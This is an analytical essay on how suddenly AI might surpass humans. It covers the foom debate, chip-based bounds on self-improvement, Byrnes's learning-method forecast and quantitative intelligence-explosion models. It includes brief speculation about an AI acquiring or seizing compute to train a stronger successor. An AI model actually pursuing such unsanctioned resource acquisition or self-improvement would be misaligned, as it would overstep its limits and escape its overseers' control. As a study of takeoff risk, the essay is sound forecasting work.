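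The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of our success to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. A person without this inheritance is not very capable alone, and well-equipped explorers have starved where local people lived comfortably. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly links our most distinctive achievements to the large communities of knowledge that language, and above all writing, made possible. People have had roughly modern brains for at least a hundred thousand years but science for only a few centuries.

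Vinding concludes that the step from chimpanzees to modern people can't happen again. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that improves from one generation to the next. We have both, and going from having neither to having both is possible only once. A machine could improve on our physics, but our theories already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so it can't repeat the leap from having no physics at all. Vinding also thinks we can understand a good deal about minds more capable than ours, since we can apply physics, economics and game theory to them, whereas chimpanzees can't apply any theory to us.

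This is a good reason not to expect the same leap again, but machines might make a different one, because a copied program starts with everything the original had learned. If culture was powerful because it let knowledge accumulate, a faster way to accumulate knowledge could matter a great deal.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so they are much worse at it than an animal with such a brain could be. Once our ancestors began to benefit from tools and culture, they could improve quickly because many easy improvements were still available. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so they should find the easy improvements early, and AI should become useful gradually. This argument is strongest for skills that developers can measure and sell. They may neglect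 other skills for years, and progress in those could then be as quick as it was for our ancestors.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards still hunt them. Being somewhat more intelligent than another species doesn't always bring control over it, and human control over other animals grew along with our weapons and our numbers.

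The chimpanzee comparison shows that a difference between brains can matter enormously. The experiment with Viki, a chimpanzee raised in a human home, suggested that a human upbringing doesn't give an ape human abilities. But the size of the eventual gap between the two species depended on what human brains could do with culture over thousands of years, so we can infer little from it about how suddenly one improved machine would pull ahead.

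### Strange intelligence

All of these comparisons assume that we can rank chimpanzees, people and machines on a single scale. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. No one knows the right order. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, so in this respect its memory is better than most people's. Kelly expects AI to lead to many new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways but none better in every way.

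Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways that no person does, sometimes within one subject. A model that can solve doctoral problems in chemistry may fail at simple questions about everyday events, which a person with the same skill in chemistry could answer. They see no neutral way to rank such a mind against ours, since any overall score depends on how someone weights the tasks. They also note that people would look bad by many standards other than our own, since we have tiny working memories and are slow at arithmetic.

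Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example of strangeness is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, though a network now gives it the wrong label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks make such errors by responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that networks understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to our own optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't share them. They conclude that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. A high IQ score isn't proof of general intelligence in a machine either, because scores that go along with other abilities in people may not do so in machines.

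The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left 8 of its 38 tests out of its scale because they were easy for people and hard for AI, such as visual puzzles and questions that need common sense. When it put them back, the average person ranked above the specialists. This was partly because data was missing. Ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, and specialists had mostly taken the scientific ones. When the researchers filled in likely scores for the specialists, most of the specialist groups moved back above the average person. But more data can't make one scale fit if people outscore a model on puzzles and score below it on chemistry.

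A late summer 2026 version with four scales gave a more believable picture. The best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with educated non-specialists at long computer tasks, and below human experts at abstract puzzles. These results are still uncertain, because most models had taken only a few of the tests.

A single scale can still be useful for comparing minds of a similar kind. Both people and AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so one number can summarise ability within each group. A single scale works less well for ranking people and models together. Strange intelligence doesn't make superintelligence impossible, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think superintelligence is unlikely. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from us.

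### Freelance work in the month of the Riemann proof

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) tests whether AI agents can do whole jobs that people were paid for. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include software, design, architecture and data analysis. Scale AI, which helped create the index, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth about $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where they rate the AI's work at least as good.

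The best agent scored 2.5% at the start, equivalent to six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though the testers had also improved the software through which the models work. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis that same month, but the best agent still fell short of an ordinary freelancer on nearly six in ten projects.

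Whole jobs bring out an uneven ability profile because one weak skill can spoil the result. Suppose a project has ten parts, and an agent does nine of them to a professional standard 99% of the time but manages the tenth, perhaps checking how a drawing looks, only 5% of the time. If the parts are independent, its chance of completing the project is

0.99<sup>9</sup> × 0.05 ≈ 4.6%

If the weak skill improves to 45% and nothing else changes, the chance rises to about 41%. A score like this can therefore stay low while a model becomes superhuman at most parts of the work, then climb very quickly once developers fix the weak skill. The gap to human level may also be smaller than it looks. A second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't match the first every time, so humans would probably score well below 100% on this index.

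## Does a sudden jump require a mind built on new principles?

An AI agent may fail a freelance project because it lacks one skill, and succeed once developers add that skill. Some writers think AI as a whole similarly lacks one or a few ideas about how to build a mind, and that its abilities will jump when somebody finds them. Others think no such ideas exist, and that AI will improve only as fast as people and machines can add computing power, data and small refinements.

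### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated it again before an audience in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014. Yudkowsky called the jump "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him describing it as a fast, local increase in ability, over weeks or hours rather than years, after which one AI could quickly develop technology that would take people decades.

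He expected the jump to be local because he thought ability depends mainly on architecture, the general design by which a mind learns and reasons. If so, a small team with a few good insights into architecture could overtake everyone else.

Hanson thought that content mattered more, meaning the huge stock of particular facts, skills and tricks that a capable mind accumulates. In his view, no team can produce much of it alone, so teams buy and copy from one another and stay roughly in step. He also argued from history. *Tracing the steps*, a summary of the debate, lists three inventions that he thought had made progress at least ten times faster: language, farming and industry. The places that industrialised first gained an advantage but did not take over the world.

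Hanson also expected rapid change. He thought the first human-level machines would be software copies of human brains, and one of his essays in the book that he, Yudkowsky and colleagues made from the debate is titled "Emulations Go Foom". Such copies would think just as we do, but anyone with enough hardware could make millions of them, and the whole economy could grow much faster. AI has since advanced far more quickly than brain copying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano, whose objection to the chimpanzee comparison was discussed earlier, as the new leading advocate of gradual progress.

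Large language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader thought Yudkowsky had greatly overrated clever algorithms relative to more resources. The best models do come from large companies with enormous data centres, and most of their content comes from people's writing. But a single general architecture absorbs all this content without anyone entering facts by hand, and the same network can handle law, poetry and programming, both of which are closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

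### Cannell's bound from chips

Cannell sides with Hanson because he sees the brain as a universal learner. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced similar general solutions for intelligence in several distant lineages. Engineers then reached the same solution, neural networks that approximate ideal statistical reasoning. If evolution and engineering both led to the same design, a far better one is probably very hard to find.

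He compares this with video games. Whenever a more powerful console came out, programmers soon learned to use nearly all of its capacity, and then had to wait for the next one. No engineer, however clever, will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari.

The two searches were not independent enough to support this argument, since engineers took the idea of neural networks from the brain. Evolution also can't reach designs that lack a path of small, useful steps, as Yudkowsky points out in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. For example, no animal has steel bones, though engineers build skyscrapers with steel frames.

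If Cannell is right that software can't leap ahead, an AI that wants a much better successor must find the computation to train it. In 2023 he put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so together they could do

1,000,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day

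He then estimated how much computation it takes to train a human-level mind. The brain's synapses do the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> chip operations a second. Over about 32 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, that comes to 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Chips are slow at fetching data from memory, so he raised the range to between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>.

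By the upper estimate, an AI that controlled all these chips could train one human-level system a day. Cannell assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times as much computation, so a system one level higher would take about 12 days. By the lower estimate, the AI could go up two levels in just over a day and a third within two weeks. The bound therefore rules out a jump of many levels within hours, but not a large jump within weeks.

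Cannell thinks even that is unlikely in practice. He guessed that only about a tenth of the chips were available to rent at any time, and that renting all of them would have cost $20 million a day. Spreading the training across the planet might also use the chips so inefficiently that each cycle took 10 to 100 times as long.

The supply of chips has grown a great deal since 2023. If there are now, say, 20 million chips of the power Cannell assumed, they could do about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a day, enough for 17 training runs at his upper estimate. But if a leading developer's training run now takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the same chips could complete fewer than two a day. More chips allow more runs a day only if the supply grows faster than the computation each run takes. Still, on these figures, a company with a twentieth of the supply would already have the million chips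 that Cannell treated as the whole world's stock, so its AI wouldn't need to seize any to reach that number.

The bound also applies only to successors trained from scratch. The reasoning training that developers introduced around 2024 improved existing networks without repeating their pretraining. An AI that found more such improvements could make several of them with the compute needed for one full training run.

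### Byrnes's opposite forecast

Byrnes also believes that most of the brain learns from scratch by a general method, but he expects a very sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as about 100 million copies of one small unit, each with roughly six layers. There are dozens of theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, he says, a simulation based on it could see, talk, do science and run a company. No simulation comes close, so he concludes that researchers have yet to discover the brain's learning method. He also thinks language models will never match it.

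He and Cannell therefore disagree about how much of the brain's method engineers already have. Cannell thinks they have the essentials. Byrnes thinks they lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that whoever finds it will need very little computation. He guesses that training a human-level AI would take a thousand times less than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so this would be 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. On ten high-end chips, the training would take

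2 × 10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (10 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

The million chips in Cannell's calculation could complete more than 4,000 such runs a day, rather than one. Cannell's bound is therefore no obstacle if Byrnes is right about how much computation learning needs. Byrnes's guess is a fifth of even Cannell's lowest figure for the computation a brain does in 32 years. He bases it on his views about which of the brain's activities count as useful computation, and those views are hard to check while nobody knows how the cortex works.

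Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He thinks getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of research. He compares it to AlphaZero, which also started without human examples. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

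This jump wouldn't need AI that improves AI. Bostrom described the speed of improvement as effort divided by the difficulty of making progress. Many forecasters expect a fast takeoff because AIs doing AI research will multiply the effort. Byrnes expects one because the difficulty will fall sharply once somebody has the right method. He says that by the time an AI built with that method is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at nearly everything else too, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. He guessed in 2025 that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

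One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now if it existed. Byrnes replies that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might still have an elegant solution. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, has since proved the hypothesis with Claude, in 17 million lines. A shorter proof may exist, but mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in this one, so the hypothesis is now a weak example of a problem that stayed unsolved for lack of one simple idea.

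### Would a weaker version come first?

The longest reply to Byrnes's essay grants that there may be a new kind of AI, but not that it would arrive suddenly. New technologies usually work badly before they work well. The reply argues that somebody would use the same method inefficiently on a huge cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, and that the resulting system would already automate much of AI research. Developers could also get useful results sooner by combining an early version with language models or training it partly on human text.

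According to the reply, a simple core also might not be quick to develop. The main ideas behind today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but turning them into today's systems took years of research.

Byrnes answers that something has to slow the process down. His critics can claim that developers would use any one advantage, such as speed or copying, early to make up for other weaknesses, but they can't claim this about every advantage. He argues that at least one obstacle must let the AI become impressive and then hold it back for years, and he can't see what it would be. The reply is that the first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and reducing that could take years.

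The AlphaZero comparison leaves this open. The reply estimates that going from a skilled Go player's level to a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If a human-level run needs only Byrnes's ten chips for 23 days, 300 times as much would take 3,000 chips for the same period, which many companies could afford. But if it needs Cannell's 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 300 times as much would have occupied every high-end chip in the world in 2023 for nearly a year.

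A wasteful version seems more likely to come first, because companies now own enough chips to run one. But that might give the world only a year or two of warning, and Byrnes would then be wrong mainly about how impressive the AI was at the start of his two years.

### When might a new method arrive?

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that even if AI needs a new method, it could arrive soon and change little about the pace. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, one version of the rule gives the probability of waiting at least another *t* years as

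*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

This is 50% when *t* equals *a*, and 75% when *t* is a third of *a*. The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017, nine years before the essay, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. By the same reasoning, there is a 25% chance of an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, within about five years.

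ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building up computing power, which companies now have. He expects them to look seriously for a new method only if language models stop improving. In that case, he thinks, they would find one among existing proposals after a few months of confusion, and progress would continue from where language models had stopped, at about the same rate.

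Lindy's law is a weak guide here, because it's easy to pick out the breakthroughs in hindsight. Readers pointed out that Alexander's list omits several other methods that once excited researchers. A different method might also run badly on today's chips, which companies designed for today's networks.

Alexander's point about computing power also partly undercuts his conclusion. If companies already own enough chips to run an inefficient method, and somebody finds one that needs a thousandth as much computation, those chips can run it at a vast scale straight away. A larger stock of chips would allow a larger jump. His conclusion that progress will be steady depends on the new method being only somewhat better than the old one, which Byrnes denies.

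### The imitation argument

Byrnes has another reason to think that language models are a poor guide to what comes next. They became useful quickly because they had so much human writing to imitate, but that writing contains only what people already know, so they must learn in some other way to go further. A method that never relied on imitation would start more slowly, but there would be no reason for its progress to slow near the human level.

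Language models now go beyond imitation mainly through training by reward, which provides information slowly. If a model writes 10,000 tokens while trying to solve a problem and is then scored only on whether its answer was right, it gains at most one bit of information. Training on 10,000 tokens of human text would have corrected its predictions up to 10,000 times. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes infers that reward makes only a small change to what pretraining produced. He also cites research on earlier models, in which a model without reward training could usually find the same answers as one with it if it had a thousand tries.

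A small change can still have a large effect. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1<sup>20</sup>, or one in 100 billion billion. If training by reward raises the success rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%

Byrnes uses an example like this to argue that the trained model may not have discovered anything new, because it could already do every step. That fairly explains where its knowledge came from, but for takeoff it matters more that the model went from practically never solving such problems to solving a third of them. Readers asked why companies would devote a substantial share of their computation to reward, perhaps 20%, if it did so little. Byrnes replied that it improves the abilities they care about, and that the only way to get these with less computation is to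 imitate a model that already has them.

This also bears on Hanson's side of the debate. If the leading company has to pay for slow training by reward, while its rivals can imitate the results relatively cheaply, one team would find it hard to get far ahead unless it kept its best model to itself.

### Have models stalled at the human level?

Progress since 2025 doesn't seem to have stopped at the human level, at least for work that a computer can check. An AI system has beaten every finalist in a world programming contest. Models have gone less far where checking is slower or more subjective. They are only about level with professional forecasters, and the best agent still falls short on most freelance projects. This is roughly the pattern to expect if imitation takes models close to the human level and they then need reliable feedback to go beyond it.

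Byrnes claims that language models can't keep building new concepts on top of new concepts for years, as people have done since prehistory. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, and doubts that they would develop a science of their own. On a small scale, deaf children in Nicaragua did something like this when they created a new sign language, complete with grammar, without a full language to learn from. Byrnes doesn't claim that language models will stop improving. In February 2026 he said that "plateau" had been the wrong word, and supposed that he would have been surprised by how much they could already do.

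One reply is that each generation of models could learn from the best work of the last, as students learn from textbooks. Byrnes expects mistakes to build up if models train on their own conclusions, since each generation would learn the last one's errors as facts. That is a danger where nothing catches the errors, but proof-checking software catches them in mathematics. Experiments catch many of them in AI research, because they show whether a new training method improves a model's results. So the ceiling may limit progress least in AI research, the field that an intelligence explosion depends on, though experiments can't show researchers which questions are worth asking.

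The evidence fits less well with Byrnes's 2025 forecast that language models would help AI researchers only as ordinary software tools do. In *TasteVal*, a language model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did. The model was given the problems, so the result doesn't show that models can invent the new method Byrnes has in mind. But it weakens the assumption that people will find that method without much help from models. If language models find it, the jump would come after AI had changed research a great deal, rather than in a world much like today's.

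### Can specialised minds explode?

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He holds that no intelligence is general. An octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a person in being a person, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that our environment is what now limits us. If so, a better brain alone would achieve little, and an AI that designed better brains wouldn't set off an explosion.

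Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, someone who has seen a coin land heads, tails, heads, tails many times will expect the pattern to continue, but it breaks at the next toss in half of the possible sequences that begin this way.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky answers that the real world is not a random draw from all possible problems. It has regularities, and some methods can learn more of them than others. Suppose one program always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives the next head a probability of

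(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed program is right from the start, and the program using Laplace's rule comes close after a few hundred tosses. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed program stays wrong forever, while Laplace's rule soon adjusts. But Laplace's rule can't learn that heads and tails alternate, which a person notices easily. Generality therefore comes in degrees. Humans have enough of it to work on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for, and a mind can be more general than ours without being good at every conceivable problem.

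Chollet's evidence about culture is stronger. He notes that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky replies that human children evolved to grow up around other people, so there was no selection for brains that could develop alone. He adds that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in three days by playing against itself. Go is unusually well suited to this method, because the rules are simple and the program could play as many games as it needed. But language models don't have to do without culture, because they learn from the record of human civilisation during training.

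Even if every mind is specialised, that alone doesn't settle whether an explosion will happen. Chalmers's version of the argument needs growth in only one capacity, such as skill at building AI. A system specialised in AI research could improve its successors in that skill while remaining bad at unrelated tasks. Chollet's best point is that better minds may have to wait for something outside themselves. That would slow a humanlike machine as much as a strange one, and Hanson and Cannell make a similar point about resources.

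### Likeness and speed

Comparing four of these authors shows how little the speed of takeoff depends on whether AI is like us:

| Author | What the AI would be like | How fast it would pull ahead | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | Brain-like, with a mind copied largely from human text | Gradually | Supply of chips |
| Byrnes | Brain-like in how it learns, but without human drives by default | Within about two years | Discovery of one learning method |
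| Yudkowsky (2008) | Probably very unlike us | Within weeks or hours | Insights into architecture |
| Chollet | Specialised for its own tasks and surroundings | No explosion | Environment and culture |

Cannell and Byrnes both expect brain-like machines but disagree about how fast AI will advance. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect a sudden jump, but only Yudkowsky thinks it requires going beyond the brain's design. Byrnes's machine would use a method that brains already use but engineers have not yet built, so a method can transform AI without making it unlike a human mind.

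Learning from human text is one kind of likeness that probably does affect the speed. A machine that starts from human text can do some useful work early, so people can sell what it produces, watch it improve and notice many of its faults along the way. A machine that learns everything for itself may produce nothing worth selling until it is close to our level, even if it learns exactly as a child's brain does. The source of an AI's knowledge may therefore be a better guide to how much warning we would get than its resemblance to a brain.

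## How does the gap enter quantitative forecasts of an intelligence explosion?

A forecast of how suddenly AI would pull ahead depends on how fast AI gets better at AI research and how fast that research gets harder. The most detailed forecasting model has no quantity that represents how similar human and machine minds are. It does include the capability gap, because the forecasters measure an AI's skill against the spread between ordinary and outstanding human researchers.

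### From Bostrom's ratio to an equation

Under both Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty and Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the explosion continues only if the extra effort a smarter machine puts in keeps up with the growing difficulty of the next step.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns this race into simulations. The project is a small forecasting group, whose main authors here are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Their simulations follow a leading AI company through three stages:

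1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends when the company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
2. AI catches up in research taste. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them, so that human researchers no longer add anything.
3. AI researchers improve AI by themselves. They may reach superintelligence within months, or progress may fizzle out until the company gets more computing power.

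The core of the mathematics is short. Let *S* be the efficiency of the company's software, meaning how much it gets from a given amount of training computation. Research effort is taste (the value of an average experiment) multiplied by throughput (the number of experiments the company completes in a month). Then

monthly increase in *S* = *S*<sup>1 − *b*</sup> × taste × throughput

The number *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate:

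growth rate = (taste × throughput) ÷ *S*<sup>*b*</sup>

This is Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty. Better software also makes the AI a better researcher, so we suppose that taste rises as *S*<sup>*m*</sup>. If throughput and training computation stay fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *S*<sup>*m* − *b*</sup>, so it rises as software improves only if *m* is greater than *b*.

If *m* − *b* is 0.2, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. If *m* − *b* is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The difference compounds, so if the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take just under three years in the first case and about ten years in the second. In the first case the equation also gives infinitely many doublings within four years, which can't happen, so a limit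 on ability or resources must slow growth at some point.

In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, intelligence levels off not far above where it started. In this equation, software keeps doubling even when *m* is less than *b*, because the researchers work on each doubling for as long as it takes, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Throughput and computation don't stay fixed in practice. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips provide 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows to 2.5 times its previous level, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, and better chips and higher spending alone multiply it by nearly four. So AI could improve quickly even without an explosion in software.

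### Human researchers as the ruler

Nobody can observe *m* directly, so the AI Futures Project builds it from two estimates. The first is how much more the top researcher at a leading company gets from each experiment than the median researcher does. In August 2026, the three authors' central guesses were all between 4 and 4.35 times. The second is how quickly AI improves from the median researcher's level towards the top researcher's as effective compute grows. They based this on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other tasks.

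Suppose AI goes from the level of the median researcher to that of the top researcher while software efficiency doubles ten times. If the top researcher gets four times as much from each experiment as the median one, taste has doubled twice, so *m* is 0.2. If the top researcher gets 16 times as much, taste has doubled four times and *m* is 0.4. With *b* at 0.3, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% longer than the one before it in the first case and about 7% less time in the second.

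So a wider human range makes an explosion more likely here, as long as AI crosses it with the same amount of progress. If a range twice as wide also takes twice as many doublings to cross, the two effects cancel out. This is the opposite of the usual reading of Yudkowsky's diagram, in which a narrow range is the reason to expect a sudden jump.

The AI Futures Project also uses the range of human ability to define superintelligence. An AI qualifies if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional. If we measure leads as multiples, and the best researcher is four times as good as the median one, a superintelligent researcher would be 16 times as good as the best. If the best were only twice as good as the median, a superintelligent researcher would need to be only four times as good as the best. A narrower human range therefore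 means an AI needs a smaller lead over the best people to count as superintelligent.

The simulations have to assume how quickly taste keeps improving beyond the level of the best human, and there is no human data to check that assumption against.

### The forecasts, and how they moved in 2026

With Lifland's estimates, better taste alone was enough to make each doubling faster than the last in 38% of the December 2025 simulations. In the median simulation it wasn't enough, and each doubling took 20% longer than the last. (These are doublings of the speed-up that AI gives to research, not of *S*, so the 20% isn't directly comparable with the 15% in my example.) In the group's previous model, built for its scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The central forecast thus changed within a year from an explosion to no explosion, mostly because the group changed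 how it estimated the improvement in taste.

In the simulations, the probability of getting from full automation of coding to superintelligence was 26% in under a year and 43% in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the simulations leave out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy.

The dates have moved too. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought them forward in April because coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, did so again in August. Their median dates for full automation of coding were:

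| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Halstead | no forecast | no forecast | January 2029 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

A calculation from the August update shows how much such dates depend on one uncertain input. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation arrives in May 2028. But Anthropic staff put the current speed-up at 4 on average in a survey, while METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low. Starting from 4 gives September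 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

The August version also took into account that a software improvement helps only after the company has trained a model with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that AI as good as the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which matches 2<sup>0.8</sup>. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

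METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. By the same arithmetic, that range implies an AI effect between 1.2 and 2.4, and a result at the low end would have been much less surprising. In a rerun of the model that kept only the simulated histories matching the 1.7, half reached the milestone by February 2027. I would not put much weight on that date, since it comes from rare runs of a model that had just failed to predict the present. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, though the same rare runs were used to judge which settings were plausible for one of them.

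The group's forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they revised this to about 75%. By November they judged that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Forethought's estimates

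In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit, approached the same question without measuring taste. They asked how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort that has gone into it doubles, and called this number *r*. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so progress speeds up by itself when *r* is greater than 1.

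In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If effort is proportional to software efficiency, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last:

- at 0.4, about 2.8 times as long
- at 1.2, about 0.89 times as long
- at 3.6, about 0.61 times as long

They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

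The AI Futures Project objects that the number of parallel workers is an unnatural unit, because an explosion depends most on how well AI chooses its experiments. It also objects that Davidson and Houlden assume no growth in the company's computing power. The taste approach has less data to draw on, since far more is available on how quickly algorithms have become efficient than on how much researchers differ in judgement. On the central estimates available in 2025, one method implied acceleration and the other slowdown, though both sets of authors gave the opposite outcome a large probability.

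### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could accelerate for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. He notes that good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and chips are running into physical limits. He also points out that in chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly steady gains in performance.

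The usual example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that sustaining it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. That sounds discouraging, but transistor counts doubled about 20 times over roughly four decades, while the number of researchers needed doubled only about four times:

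*b* ≈ log<sub>2</sub> 18 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.2

If the number of chip researchers had doubled whenever chips did, effort would have risen much faster than difficulty. Research can therefore accelerate even as it gets steadily harder, if the researchers are machines that run on its results. The margin may be much smaller for AI software. Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 corresponds to a *b* of about 0.83, so a modest error in their estimate could reverse the result.

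Thorstad's point about chess is harder to assess because it depends on the scale used to measure skill. Each equal gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so the same record is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. For a forecast, we need to know how much a gain in ability speeds up research. If exponentially better software made an AI only linearly better at choosing experiments, the growth in taste would eventually fall behind the growth in difficulty, and Thorstad would be right about the outcome.

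### The slow tenth

An uneven ability profile affects these forecasts more than an average level of ability would suggest. Suppose AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% as slow as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

Cognitive distance changes the forecast mainly because an AI that is brilliant at nearly every part of research, but no help with one, gives a much smaller boost than its best abilities suggest. Suppose an AI speeds up the tasks that take 90% of research time by a factor of 100 and leaves the other 10% at human speed. Research as a whole then goes about nine times faster, which is less than if the AI were ten times faster at everything. Making the fast part a million times faster would raise the total only to ten, while doubling the speed of the slow part would raise it to about 17.

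The same calculation also allows for a sudden jump later. If developers fix the remaining weakness and the slow tenth also becomes 100 times faster, research goes from nine times its original speed to 100 times. Uneven abilities may therefore delay an explosion and then make it more abrupt.

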